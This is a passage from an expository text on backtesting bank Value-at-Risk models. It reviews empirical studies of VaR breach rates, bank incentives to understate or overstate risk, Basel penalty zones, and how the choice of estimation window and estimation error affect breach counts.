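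A bank that deliberately understates its VaR can produce any of these patterns, because it can choose a low volatility, an estimate that adjusts slowly, or a narrow list of risks. To detect this, researchers have to compare the breaches with the bank's incentives as well as with the market.

### Five large US banks before and during the financial crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) provide the most detailed evidence on slow adjustment in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*. They used the daily trading results and 99% VaRs that five large US banks gave to the Federal Reserve, from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. They divided the data at June 2007, when the market for mortgage-backed securities began to collapse. Three of the banks used standard historical simulation. A fourth scaled its historical simulation to make it more sensitive to recent volatility, and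 the fifth simulated returns from an estimated distribution. On average, the banks' windows were about three years long and their market data were about a month out of date.

For comparison, O'Brien and Szerszen calculated benchmark VaRs from each bank's own past trading results, without any knowledge of its positions. One benchmark was historical simulation, and another was a GARCH model with normal returns. Both used a rolling two-year window and forecast one day ahead. The share of days with a breach was as follows:

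| Bank | Bank's VaR, before | GARCH, before | Bank's VaR, crisis | Historical simulation, crisis | GARCH, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | – | – | 2.7% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Bank 5 has no figures for the earlier period because its data began in 2005. Fee income in the reported results caused part of the shortage of breaches before the crisis.

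Over both periods together, the breach rates of four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%, so the count test would have passed VaRs that were much too high for years and then much too low. Tests over the whole period rejected independence for all five banks, because nearly all the breaches came after June 2007.

During the crisis, the evidence for clustering is more mixed than O'Brien and Szerszen's summary suggests. The Markov and duration tests both rejected independence for banks 1, 4 and 5 at the 5% level, but neither did for banks 2 and 3. Bank 2 had the worst record, with a breach on one day in ten, and its VaR stayed so low throughout the crisis that breaches were unlikely to cluster at any particular time. A test for clustering can therefore miss slow adjustment in VaR if the test period contains only the turbulent phase.

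The GARCH benchmark reduced the breach rate substantially at banks 2 and 4, only slightly at banks 1 and 3, and not at all at bank 5. Its advantage was clearer in the timing of breaches, where the Markov test rejected independence only for bank 4 and the duration test rejected it for none of the banks.

Assuming fatter tails did not reliably reduce breaches. At banks 1, 3 and 5, GARCH models with non-normal returns mostly had somewhat fewer breaches than the normal version. At banks 2 and 4, which had a few extreme losses, these models had more. With a Student-t distribution, the breach rate was 7.1% at bank 2 and 3.6% at bank 4. Because the tails and the volatility equation were estimated together, an extreme loss counted partly as evidence of fat tails instead of higher volatility. The volatility forecast therefore rose less, and the VaR was too low on the following days.

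### How quickly the VaRs moved

O'Brien and Szerszen measured the speed of each VaR with a frequency decomposition. This splits the variance of a series into fast fluctuations, which complete a cycle within a week, a month or a quarter, and slower ones. They did the same for the absolute daily profit or loss, their measure of realised volatility. During the crisis, fluctuations with cycles of up to a quarter made up these shares of the variance:

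| Bank | Absolute profit or loss | Bank's VaR | Historical simulation | GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 4% | 81% |
| 2 | 98% | 10% | 3% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 22% | 12% | 53% |
| 4 | 97% | 15% | 3% | 32% |
| 5 | 80% | 11% | 4% | 32% |

They interpret the gap between the first two columns as a sign that bank VaRs moved too slowly. But the first column is not a fair target for a volatility forecast. Absolute results vary from day to day even if volatility is constant, so a perfect VaR would fluctuate less than the results. In a series of pure noise, about 97% of the variance would come from cycles of up to 63 days.

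The comparison with GARCH and the path of the VaRs over time are more convincing. Trading results became much more volatile early in the crisis and stayed volatile, but the average bank VaR rose only gradually until late 2008. The VaRs of different banks also moved closely together, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.82. O'Brien and Szerszen attribute these correlations to the same slow increase at every bank rather than to simultaneous reactions to market news.

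### Better coverage with weaker predictions

Despite their breaches, bank VaRs were on the whole better than the GARCH benchmark at predicting how large the next day's profit or loss would be. The table gives the correlation between each VaR and the absolute result on the following day:

| Bank | Bank's VaR, before | GARCH, before | Bank's VaR, crisis | GARCH, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | −0.004 | 0.132 | 0.166 |
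| 2 | 0.156 | 0.245 | 0.071 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.211 | 0.162 | 0.078 |
| 4 | 0.301 | 0.111 | −0.035 | −0.035 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.389 | 0.295 |

The advantage did not hold in every case. GARCH did better at bank 2 before the crisis and at bank 1 during it. Neither method predicted anything at banks 2 and 4 during the crisis.

A VaR can be too low, and so have too many breaches, but still predict changes in volatility well. Halving every VaR would not change the correlation with volatility, but with normal returns it would raise the breach rate from 1% to 12%. Bank VaRs were too low in the crisis, yet they contained information that the benchmarks lacked. A bank that cuts its positions today can lower its VaR today, but a model based on past trading results reflects the change only gradually.

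The GARCH forecasts had the opposite weakness. They rose sharply after a large one-day loss and were often too high over the following days. During the crisis, the correlation between the GARCH volatility forecast and its error (the absolute result minus the forecast) ranged from −0.31 to −0.79, so results tended to fall well below high forecasts. Forecasts that are too high weaken the correlation with later results but cause no breaches, so the breach count favoured GARCH even where its forecasts tracked volatility less well.

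O'Brien and Szerszen suggest that a bank could revalue its current positions at past market prices, as in historical simulation, and fit a GARCH model to the resulting series. This would give a VaR for the whole portfolio, but it wouldn't show which positions the risk came from.

### Deliberate understatement

A bank that understates its VaR needs less capital now, and its requirement rises later only if enough breaches occur. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks understate VaR when capital is scarce. Their main sample covers 16 commercial banks from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, with 497 quarterly observations of a 99% VaR. The saving could matter to a bank, since in 2008 the capital requirement based on VaR averaged 4.1% of the banks' core capital and reached 13.3% at one of them.

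The test relies on the fact that when a bank takes more risk, its VaR should rise but its breach probability should stay at 1%. If breaches become more frequent after a bank's equity has fallen, greater risk-taking alone cannot explain the increase.

Begley and colleagues regressed the number of breaches in each quarter on the bank's ratio of equity to assets at the start of that quarter. They included a separate constant for every bank, which removes lasting differences in modelling skill, and one for every quarter, which removes shocks common to all banks. When the ratio was one standard deviation lower, a bank had 1.17 more breaches in the quarter that followed, compared with a sample average of 0.54 breaches per quarter. They estimate that this increase corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. The binomial arithmetic gives a similar figure. Adding 1.17 to the 0.63 breaches expected in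 63 days implies a VaR about 18% too low if returns are normal.

The regression cannot rule out that a bank's model became worse for innocent reasons just as its equity fell. Begley and colleagues therefore also used the boundary between the Basel green and yellow zones. A bank with up to three breaches in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone, and has good reason to be cautious. With four to eight, it can expect the extra scrutiny of the yellow zone anyway, so it has less reason to avoid further breaches. If the quality of models doesn't change abruptly at this boundary, a jump in breaches there suggests that incentives are the cause.

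Banks above the boundary had 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those below it. Among banks with two to seven recent breaches, the figures were 2.48 and 0.50. Low equity also had a stronger effect above the boundary, although the p-value of this difference was 0.06.

The boundary test is less decisive than these averages suggest, because only 24 of its 445 observations were in the yellow group. Banks with many recent breaches are also more likely to have a poor model or be in a turbulent market, and both conditions tend to last. With so few yellow observations, it is hard to distinguish a jump at the boundary from a steady rise in breaches across it.

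Other results fit the incentive explanation. The effect of low equity was larger at banks with big trading operations and after a fall in the bank's share price. Reported VaRs also responded less to past market volatility when equity was low. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, a bank with equity one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more breaches.

Slow VaRs could produce much of the same pattern without any intent to understate risk. A bank suffers losses in a turbulent market, its equity falls, and breaches continue in the next quarter because the VaR has not caught up. The constant for each quarter removes the effect of turbulence that hits all banks equally, but not of turbulence in one bank's positions. Begley and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because banks update their models frequently, but O'Brien and Szerszen found that bank VaRs took months to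 adjust, which weakens that argument. The evidence for some strategic understatement is substantial, but the estimate of 20% probably includes some ordinary model error.

### US bank breaches since 2020

Public filings give a count of breaches for all US banks that use internal models, about three dozen in recent years. Risk.net collected the figures in *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* (2025) and *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* (2025).

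| Period | Breaches per quarter, all banks |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2020 | 207 |
| Second quarter of 2020 to third quarter of 2021 | 7 or fewer |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 to first quarter of 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 9 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 15 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 34 |

Risk.net describes the rise from late 2021 as a severe test that some models failed, but 34 banks with correct VaRs would have about 21 breaches in a quarter of 63 trading days. The counts of 10 to 30 were therefore close to what correct models would produce, and the quarters with seven or fewer were unusual. Only in the first quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025 did the banks as a group have clearly more breaches than expected.

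Some banks can have too many breaches even when the total across all banks is normal. In the second quarter of 2023, four banks had ten breaches between them, whereas four correct models would have had two or three. Risk.net names Huntington Bancshares and HSBC North America among the banks that exceeded their VaRs repeatedly, which suggests faults in particular models.

The 34 breaches of 2025 followed President Trump's announcement of import tariffs in April. According to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*, the largest US banks lost $631 million on their breach days, in a quarter when trading revenue reached a record. So a profitable quarter is not evidence that the VaR was right. In Europe, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank had two breaches each in April, as Risk.net reported in *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*.

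Breaches then became rare again, and only three US banks had any in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4*. But in the first quarter of 2026, Goldman Sachs had three breaches, and JP Morgan and Bank of America had two each, as *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* reported. In the third quarter, the number of breaches at US banks more than doubled, and Goldman Sachs and Bank of America received higher capital multipliers, according to *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* (Buttle, 2026).

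### The regime-shift defence

Banks can argue that no model predicts a sudden change in markets, so breaches that follow one are not due to a flaw in the model. The Basle Committee partly accepted this in its exception for banks in the red zone. If the breaches come from a regime shift, in which many volatilities and correlations change at once, a supervisor might only require the bank to adapt its model as quickly as possible. But the Committee reserved this exception for "the most extraordinary circumstances".

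The defence that a rise in volatility was a surprise is strongest for the first breaches after it. After a few very large losses, a forecaster knows that volatility has risen. The longer the breaches continue, the more they reflect how slowly the model adjusts rather than the surprise.

Data from the financial crisis can be used to estimate how many breaches a faster model could have prevented. The simple GARCH benchmark had about a third as many breaches as the bank's own VaR at bank 2, and about half as many at bank 4. Bank 2 therefore could not defend most of its breaches as unforeseeable, nor could bank 4 defend about half of its. That defence is more plausible for banks 1, 3 and 5, where the benchmark did little or no better. Even the benchmark's breach rate was two to three times the target at every bank. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a model that allows for sudden jumps in trading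 results, but it responded slowly and had frequent, large breaches.

O'Brien and Szerszen point to a precedent for the crisis in an earlier study by Berkowitz and O'Brien, which found that breaches at six large US banks clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. In both cases, the banks' VaRs were conservative in normal times and too low when markets became unstable.

The first quarter of 2020 fits the Committee's allowance much better. Breaches were about ten times as frequent as expected, many banks had them at once, and regulators largely disregarded them because of the emergency. But the low counts afterwards do not prove that the banks adapted their models quickly, since a VaR that adjusts slowly also has few breaches once volatility falls.

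The 2025 tariff announcement could explain why many banks had breaches in the same weeks, but a single regime shift cannot account for breaches spread over several quarters, as at JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs. JP Morgan's two breaches in the second quarter of 2025 brought its total to six in nine months, according to *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs*, so four of them came before April. Goldman Sachs also had six over the four quarters to March 2026: two in the second quarter of 2025, none in the third, one in the fourth and three in the first quarter of 2026.

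## Too few breaches

If returns are normal, a volatility forecast that is 20% too high produces breaches of the 99% VaR on about 0.3% of days instead of 1%. The forecast is still wrong, even though the shortage of breaches looks like a safety margin. When a bank's capital requirement is a multiple of its VaR, a VaR that is 20% too high means the bank must hold 20% more capital. Trading limits based on VaR also become tighter, so a desk whose VaR is twice the correct figure can take only half the risk its managers intended.

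An overstated VaR is also less informative about risk, because the size of the overstatement usually differs between banks and changes over time. A higher VaR therefore no longer reliably means a riskier portfolio. If every VaR were exactly double its correct value, readers could halve it and lose no information.

### Six US banks, 1998 to 2000

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) provided the first evidence from banks' own models in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* They compared the one-day 99% VaRs of six large US banks with daily trading results from January 1998 to March 2000 (from May 1997 for bank 5). As a benchmark, they also built a GARCH model of each bank's past trading results, with a normal multiplier and a mean that could vary over time.

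| Bank | Days | Breaches | Expected | Average VaR relative to actual 99th percentile loss | GARCH breaches | Average GARCH VaR relative to bank's VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 569 | 3 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 6 | 65% |
| 2 | 581 | 6 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 6 | 82% |
| 3 | 585 | 3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 13 | 32% |
| 4 | 573 | 0 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 746 | 1 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 12 | 37% |
| 6 | 586 | 3 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 2 | 140% |

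The banks had 16 breaches in 3,640 days, a rate of 0.44%. At four of them, the average VaR was 1.6 to 3.3 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days. Someone comparing banks 2 and 4 by their VaRs would have misjudged their relative risk by a factor of about four.

Fourteen of the 16 breaches came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. Correct VaRs would have produced about four breaches in those three months and about 33 in the other months, when the banks had only two. The VaRs therefore left a margin in ordinary months but not in the crisis, when the banks needed it. Bank 3's VaR averaged 1.6 times its 99th percentile loss, yet its three breaches, all during the crisis, exceeded the VaR by an average of 3.2 standard deviations of its daily results.

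The GARCH benchmark had 43 breaches, or 1.2% of days, with VaRs that were on average about half as high as the banks'. Losses beyond the GARCH VaRs added up to about 47 standard deviations across the six banks, compared with 39 for the banks' own VaRs. Halving the VaR increased these losses by only a fifth because the GARCH forecasts rose when volatility did. In August to October 1998, the GARCH VaRs were 80% to 250% above their average for the previous three months at four of the five banks with breaches. The banks' own VaRs ranged from 20% below their previous three-month average to 30% above it.

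The benchmark had its own faults. Twenty of its 43 breaches fell in the same three months, and tests rejected the independence of its breaches at two banks. It also had an advantage over the banks' models because Berkowitz and O'Brien fitted it to reported results, so it could account for the average level of fee income.

### Canadian and other international banks

The shortage was more extreme in Canada. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, studied the country's six largest commercial banks and found two breaches in 7,354 trading days, against an expected 74. Their estimated coefficients of overstatement for the individual banks ranged from 19% to 79%.

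Pérignon and his co-authors wrote a program to read the daily figures off graphs in the banks' annual reports, so individual values are approximate, but small reading errors could not explain 72 missing breaches. Wang and Deng (2006) fitted a GARCH model to each bank's previous 250 results in an earlier version of the work, *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?* Across the six banks, this model had 52 breaches in 5,297 days, against an expected 53.

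Finger (2005), in *Back to Backtesting*, collected similar records from the annual reports of large banks elsewhere. The table shows them alongside the two studies.

| Banks | Period | Breaches | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six US banks | 1998–2000 | 16 | 36 |
| Six Canadian banks | 1999–2005 | 2 | 74 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 2001–2004 | 3 | about 10 |
| Société Générale | 2002–2004 | 0 | about 7.5 |
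| Deutsche Bank | 2002–2004 | 0 | about 7.5 |

If breaches are independent, a correct VaR has about a 1% chance of three or fewer breaches in four years, and about a 0.05% chance of none in three years. The large US banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied also had very few breaches before the financial crisis.

In *The level and quality of Value-at-Risk disclosure by commercial banks*, Pérignon and Smith (2010) tested whether the VaRs of US and international banks predicted the volatility of later trading revenue. Historical simulation was by far the most popular method, and the VaRs it produced contained very little information about future volatility. Banks published more about their VaRs between 1996 and 2005, but the VaRs did not become more accurate.

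### Actual and hypothetical profits

Part of the shortage comes from the profits that banks compare with their VaRs. Finger distinguishes three measures:

- Actual profit and loss includes everything the trading operation earned or lost that day, including fees and the results of trades made during the day.
- Market hypothetical profit and loss is what the previous evening's positions would have gained or lost at the new market prices, if nobody had traded.
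- Model hypothetical profit and loss also keeps the positions fixed, but revalues them with the risk model's own formulas. If the model ignores changes in a bond's credit spread, so does this measure.

Fee income lowers the number of breaches because it is positive on most days and the VaR usually leaves it out. The average daily return on a share index is too small to matter, but the six US banks had average daily profits of between 0.25 and 0.96 standard deviations. If daily results are normally distributed with an average profit of 0.6 standard deviations, a 99% VaR that ignores this profit is breached on only 0.17% of days, even if its volatility forecast is perfect.

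Trading during the day has the opposite effect, because it adds gains and losses that the model leaves out. If these are independent of the results on the fixed positions and half as volatile, the breach rate is again 1.9%. Fee income averaging just over a quarter of the fixed positions' standard deviation would bring the rate back to 1%. A backtest on actual profits may therefore show the expected number of breaches because the effects of omitting fees and trading during the day cancel out.

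To check how much of the shortage of breaches fee income could explain, Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its daily results. The average breach rate rose to nearly 1%, but the rates at banks 3, 4 and 5 hardly changed, and the additional breaches at the other banks made the clustering in 1998 worse. Fee income can therefore explain a mild shortage of breaches, but not a VaR two or three times too high.

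Hypothetical profits should remove this distortion. Finger cites a study by Jaschke, Stahl and Stehle that used them for 13 German banks in 2001 and found about as many breaches as a 99% VaR should have. He concludes that the risk models were sound and that other banks had compared theirs with the wrong data. But the German evidence covers only one year, and according to Wang and Deng, four of the six Canadian banks reported hypothetical profits and still had almost no breaches.

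The label "hypothetical" may not always have been accurate. Bank of Montreal, one of the four, had losses on only 28 of 1,268 days. A portfolio that nobody trades should lose money on nearly half of all days, and National Bank of Canada's lost money on 40%. Bank of Montreal's figures therefore probably included fees or other regular income.

This income can also hide a VaR that is too low. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks they examined tested their models on profits that included fees and intraday trading, and that this could lead supervisors to accept wrong models and set capital too low. The current Basel rule uses the larger of the actual and hypothetical breach counts, which makes it harder for fees to hide them.

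Model hypothetical profits give the cleanest test of a volatility forecast. If breaches are too rare against actual profits but about as frequent as expected against model hypothetical profits, the cause is fee income or something else outside the forecast. If they are too rare against both, the forecast volatility, the correlations or the multiplier must be too high.

### Past crises and neglected diversification

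A VaR that adjusts slowly stays too high after a crisis ends. Suppose volatility was 2% during a crisis of 100 days and 1% before and after it, and that returns are normal. Historical simulation with a 500-day window then gives a 99% VaR of about 3.3% for the next 400 days, although the correct figure is 2.33%. The expected number of breaches over that period is about 0.2 instead of four. The rules of the 1990s made this worse by requiring banks to use at least a year of market data, which Berkowitz and O'Brien note ruled out a quick response to changes in volatility.

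Many banks also calculated separate VaRs for interest rates, currencies and other kinds of risk, then added them up. This sum is correct only if the large losses all happen at the same time. Under a normal distribution, two independent positions with a VaR of $10 million each have a joint VaR of $14.1 million, not $20 million. Using $20 million lowers the breach rate from 1% to 0.05%. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the sum is 15% too high.

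Several of the most conservative US banks relied heavily on adding up separate VaRs, and regulators required banks that built their total VaR from parts to use simple addition. Pérignon and his co-authors also name underestimated diversification as a cause in Canada. The Canadian banks did subtract an allowance for diversification, according to Wang and Deng, but it could be too small.

### Penalties for breaches

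Banks may also overstate VaR deliberately, because the Basel rules penalise too many breaches but not too few. The table uses the 1996 multipliers to show how strong this incentive is, assuming normal returns, independent breaches and a capital requirement equal to the multiplier times VaR.

| Reported VaR relative to correct VaR | Chance of leaving the green zone | Average multiplier | Average capital relative to a correct VaR |
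|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | 4.00 | 66% |
| 80% | 89% | 3.67 | 96% |
| 100% | 10.8% | 3.05 | 100% |
| 110% | 1.1% | 3.00 | 108% |
| 120% | under 0.1% | 3.00 | 118% |

A bank can nearly eliminate the risk of a penalty by raising its VaR 10%, but it then needs 8% more capital on average. Understating VaR reduces the capital it needs, even after the penalties. A bank that only wanted to minimise capital would therefore have too many breaches, not too few.

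In *Single-index and portfolio models for forecasting value-at-risk thresholds*, McAleer and da Veiga (2008) judged the Basel penalties too lenient because, in their forecasts for a portfolio, models with correct conditional coverage led to higher capital charges than models with too many breaches. In *It Pays to Violate*, da Veiga, Chan and McAleer (2009) argued that banks are tempted to underpredict risk because holding capital has an opportunity cost. The published version found the lowest capital charges among models with excessive breaches and proposed a different scale of penalties. In *Banks’ Next Top Model*, Sizova (2021) also concluded, from data on reported risk, penalties and model revisions, that the current penalties encourage banks to understate risk.

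Yet the banks in the US and Canadian studies had too few breaches. One reason is that the capital calculation leaves out other consequences of a breach. Wang and Deng suggest that investors and clients may take breaches as a sign of danger, and that banks want to avoid trouble with the regulator. A supervisor can also forbid a bank to use its model. These concerns should matter most to banks that don't trust their models, and Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the three banks with the most conservative VaRs had less modelling experience than the others. Banks can also have too few breaches unintentionally, because fee income offsets trading losses, old crises remain in the data used to estimate VaR, and separate VaRs are added together without allowing for diversification.

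Caution also makes more sense for banks in the green zone, which want to stay there, than for banks already in the yellow zone, as the CFA Institute (2018) notes in its summary of the study by Begley and his co-authors.

### The case for caution

A regulator may still prefer an overstated VaR to an understated one, because excess capital reduces a bank's profits somewhat each year, whereas too little capital can contribute to a failure whose costs fall partly on depositors and taxpayers. A cautious firm may have the same preference because it wants to avoid failure.

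Uncertainty about volatility is another reason to raise the VaR. In the earlier example, where the forecast is 20% too low half the time and 20% too high the other half, the forecaster has to raise the 99% VaR by about 11% to bring the breach rate down from 1.7% to 1%. This correction for uncertainty is part of a good forecast, but it doesn't justify a breach rate far below 1%.

Anyone who wants more protection can add an explicit buffer to an accurate VaR, as Basel did with its multiplier of 3. If a bank hides the buffer inside its VaR, neither its managers nor its supervisor can tell how large it is, and the US banks' experience in 1998 shows that it can disappear when losses occur.

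### One-sided and two-sided tests

The Basel zones are a one-sided test that penalises only too many breaches. A bank could report a VaR equal to the value of its whole portfolio and always stay in the green zone. This suits a supervisor who wants to prevent undercapitalisation, but a test of a forecast must be able to reject VaR figures that are too high as well as too low, as Kupiec's test does.

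Over 1,000 days, the supervisor's green zone covers zero to 14 breaches of a 99% VaR, while Kupiec's two-sided test accepts five to 16. A VaR model with three breaches therefore satisfies the supervisor but fails Kupiec's test as a forecast. A model with 15 breaches falls in the yellow zone, although Kupiec's test does not reject it.

Of the six US banks, the one-sided rule would have penalised the one whose breach count was closest to the expected number. Bank 2 had six breaches against an expected 5.8, but five of them fell within three months and would have put it in the yellow zone. Bank 4, whose VaR was more than three times too high, would have stayed in the green zone throughout. Kupiec's test rejects bank 4's VaR if the analyst uses the convention for zero breaches, and Berkowitz and O'Brien reported that it rejected bank 5's. It did not reject the VaRs of banks 3 and 6, partly because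 it has little power to detect too few breaches.

Researchers can also overlook a shortage of breaches. In *Spillover Effects in Forecasting Volatility and Value-at-Risk*, McAleer and da Veiga (2005) compared three GARCH-type models on a portfolio of four national share indices. Each model had six or seven breaches in 1,720 forecasts, when 17 were expected. Seven breaches give a Kupiec statistic of 7.9, well above the cut-off of 3.84. The paper instead compared the models by their capital charges and the size of their breaches. Two models with seven breaches each had average charges of 9.67% and 10.70%, so models with the same number of breaches can differ by about a tenth in the capital they require.

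### Ten-day VaRs from Bayesian networks

A test's design can produce too few breaches, as in *Standard and Stressed Value at Risk Forecasting Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Gross, Kruger and Toerien, 2025), which forecasts the VaR of the S&P 500 from 1991 to 2020. The researchers used a Bayesian network, a machine-learning model that represents how variables depend on one another, to predict the next day's index level from 41 economic and financial variables. They added the predicted return to a set of about five years of past returns, calculated a 99% VaR from the whole set, and multiplied it by √10 to cover ten days.

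Each of the three networks had three breaches in 7,286 days. The conventional models in the study also had few, between 0 and 21. Every model was in the Basel green zone, but Kupiec's test rejected all of them because it accepts only 50 to 94 breaches over that period. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the models are statistically inaccurate and that the Basel test is of little use here. They still call the networks' results reasonable and consider three breaches in line with what banks prefer.

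The study compared ten-day VaRs with one-day losses, so neither the green zone nor the rejection is informative. A ten-day VaR calculated this way is 3.16 times the one-day VaR. If returns are normal and the volatility forecast is right, a one-day loss would have to exceed 7.4 standard deviations to count as a breach, which should practically never happen. Even if standardised returns follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, we would expect a correct VaR to have about half a breach in the whole period, not 73, so three breaches are no evidence that the VaR was too high.

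The count also provides no evidence about the networks' predictions. Each VaR used one predicted return and 1,263 past ones, so it was almost identical to ordinary historical simulation, which had its three breaches on the same days. A fair test would compare one-day VaRs with one-day losses, or ten-day VaRs with ten-day losses, allowing for the overlap between ten-day periods. It would also need to give the predictions more weight in the VaR.

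Gross and colleagues cite another 2008 article by McAleer and da Veiga to support the view that banks prefer a few breaches to none. In their summary, banks gain by understating VaR and accepting extra breaches, as long as the number does not alarm the regulator. This explains why a bank might tolerate more breaches than the target, but not why it would want only three in 29 years. On a properly matched test, a VaR high enough to produce so few breaches would also raise the bank's capital requirement.

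## Estimation windows: fixed, rolling and expanding

A forecaster who estimates volatility from past returns must decide how far back to look. With a fixed window, the forecaster estimates the model once from the W days before the test begins and keeps the same parameters throughout. A rolling window always contains the latest W days, so the oldest day drops out whenever a new one enters. An expanding window, also called recursive, starts with W days and adds each later day without dropping any.

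A short window adapts quickly when volatility changes, but its estimates are noisy. A long window gives steadier estimates but may include many days that no longer resemble the present.

The window's effect depends on the method. In historical simulation, or with an equally weighted standard deviation, the window directly determines the level of the VaR. In a GARCH model, it determines only the parameters. The forecast still updates daily with the latest return, so even with a 1,000-day window it can respond within days. The forecaster decides separately how often to re-estimate the parameters.

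### A doubling of volatility

Suppose that returns are normal with a mean of zero, and that volatility has been 1% for years when it doubles to 2% and stays there. Fifty days later, a rolling 250-day window contains 200 calm days and 50 turbulent ones. The average variance in the window is

(200 × 1² + 50 × 2²)/250 = 1.6,

so the volatility forecast is √1.6 = 1.26%. The 99% VaR is then 2.94%, only 1.47 true standard deviations from the mean, and losses exceed it on 7.1% of days. The same calculation for other methods gives these figures:

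| Method | Volatility forecast after 50 days | Breach rate after 50 days | Expected breaches in the 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 2.00% | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.94 | 1.97% | 1.1% | 1.4 |
| Rolling, 250 days | 1.26% | 7.1% | 4.7 |
| Rolling, 500 days | 1.14% | 9.2% | 5.3 |
| Rolling, 1,000 days | 1.07% | 10.6% | 5.7 |
| Expanding, 2,500 calm days at the start | 1.03% | 11.6% | 6.0 |

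The EWMA forecast has almost caught up because returns from before the change now carry only 4.5% of the weight. The 250-day window needs a year to catch up, and the 1,000-day window needs four. The expanding window never fully catches up. After 2,500 turbulent days it would still forecast 1.58%, and losses would exceed its VaR on 3.3% of days.

When volatility falls, the same delay produces too few breaches. Suppose volatility drops from 2% back to 1% after a turbulent year. Fifty days later, the 250-day window still forecasts 1.84%. A breach then requires a loss of 4.3 true standard deviations, which happens about once in 110,000 days. Over the whole year after the drop, the expected number of breaches is about 0.3 instead of 2.5. The EWMA forecast falls to 1.07% after 50 days, which gives a breach rate of 0.7%.

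A longer window gives the turbulent year less weight but includes it for longer. With a 1,000-day window containing 250 turbulent days, the volatility forecast is 32% too high for the next 750 days, and the expected number of VaR breaches over that period is about 0.8 instead of 7.5. The forecast then starts to fall as the turbulent days leave the window, even though nothing in the market has changed.

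### The noise in short windows

These calculations use the average variance in each window, so they leave out sampling error, which is the main argument against short windows. If returns are normal, a standard deviation estimated from W days has a standard error of about 1/√(2W) of its value, or 4.5% for 250 days and 2.2% for 1,000. An EWMA with λ = 0.94 is about as precise as an equally weighted window of 32 days, so its standard error is about 12%. Even if true volatility stays at 1%, the EWMA forecast will regularly drift below 0.9% or above 1.1%.

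This noise raises the breach rate, because forecasts that are too low add more breaches than forecasts that are too high remove. With constant volatility and normal returns, losses exceed a 99% EWMA VaR on about 1.3% of days, compared with 1.04% for the 250-day window. Historical simulation is noisier than a standard deviation from the same window because it relies on the few largest losses. Its 99% VaR has a standard error of about 10% with 250 days and 5% with 1,000, and fat tails increase both.

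GARCH parameters also vary from window to window. Barendse, Kole and van Dijk (2019), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in the Presence of Estimation Error*, fitted a GARCH model to the FTSE 100 share index in rolling windows of 1,000 days, ending between 2009 and 2019. The weight on the squared surprise averaged 0.109, with a standard deviation of 0.029 across windows. Some of this variation may reflect real changes in the market, but these are hard to separate from estimation error.

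The best window depends on how often volatility changes, so having a long record doesn't settle the choice. Kuester, Mittnik and Paolella (2006), in *Value-at-Risk Prediction*, used rolling windows of 1,000 days on more than 30 years of NASDAQ Composite returns. Most of the methods they compared performed inadequately, although several would have been acceptable under the regulatory rules of the time. Berens, Weiß and Ziggel, in *Estimation window strategies for value-at-risk and expected shortfall forecasting*, compared window strategies on German shares. The choice of strategy significantly affected performance, and they preferred combining forecasts from several windows to relying on one.

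### How estimation error distorts the test

The binomial distribution does not account for estimation error, which can move the true breach probability away from p even if the model is right. If volatility is constant and the forecaster estimates it once from 500 days, an error of 3% is common. With an estimate 3% too low, losses exceed the 97.5% VaR on 2.9% of days instead of 2.5%. Over 500 test days this adds about 1.8 breaches, which is small compared with the count's standard deviation of 3.5. Over 2,500 test days it adds about nine, more than the standard deviation of 7.8. A longer test therefore makes an ordinary estimation error more likely to cause rejection.

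Escanciano and Olmo (2007), in *Backtesting Parametric Value-at-Risk with Estimation Risk*, derived the size of this effect. They split the difference between the actual and the expected count into chance, estimation risk and model risk. Estimation risk comes from having to estimate the parameters, and model risk from using the wrong model. If the model is right, the variance of the count in a long test is approximately

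T[p(1 − p) + 2aC + bV].

The first term is the binomial variance. V measures how much the breach probability varies because of estimation error, and C is the covariance between a day's breach and that day's effect on later breach probabilities. C is usually negative because a large loss is likely to be a breach, and once it enters the window it raises the volatility estimate, which makes further breaches less likely. The factors a and b depend on the window scheme and on m = T/W, the ratio of test days to estimation days. For an expanding window, W is the initial length.

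| Scheme | a | b | a if m = 5 | b if m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | m | 0 | 5 |
| Rolling, m up to 1 | m/2 | m − m²/3 | – | – |
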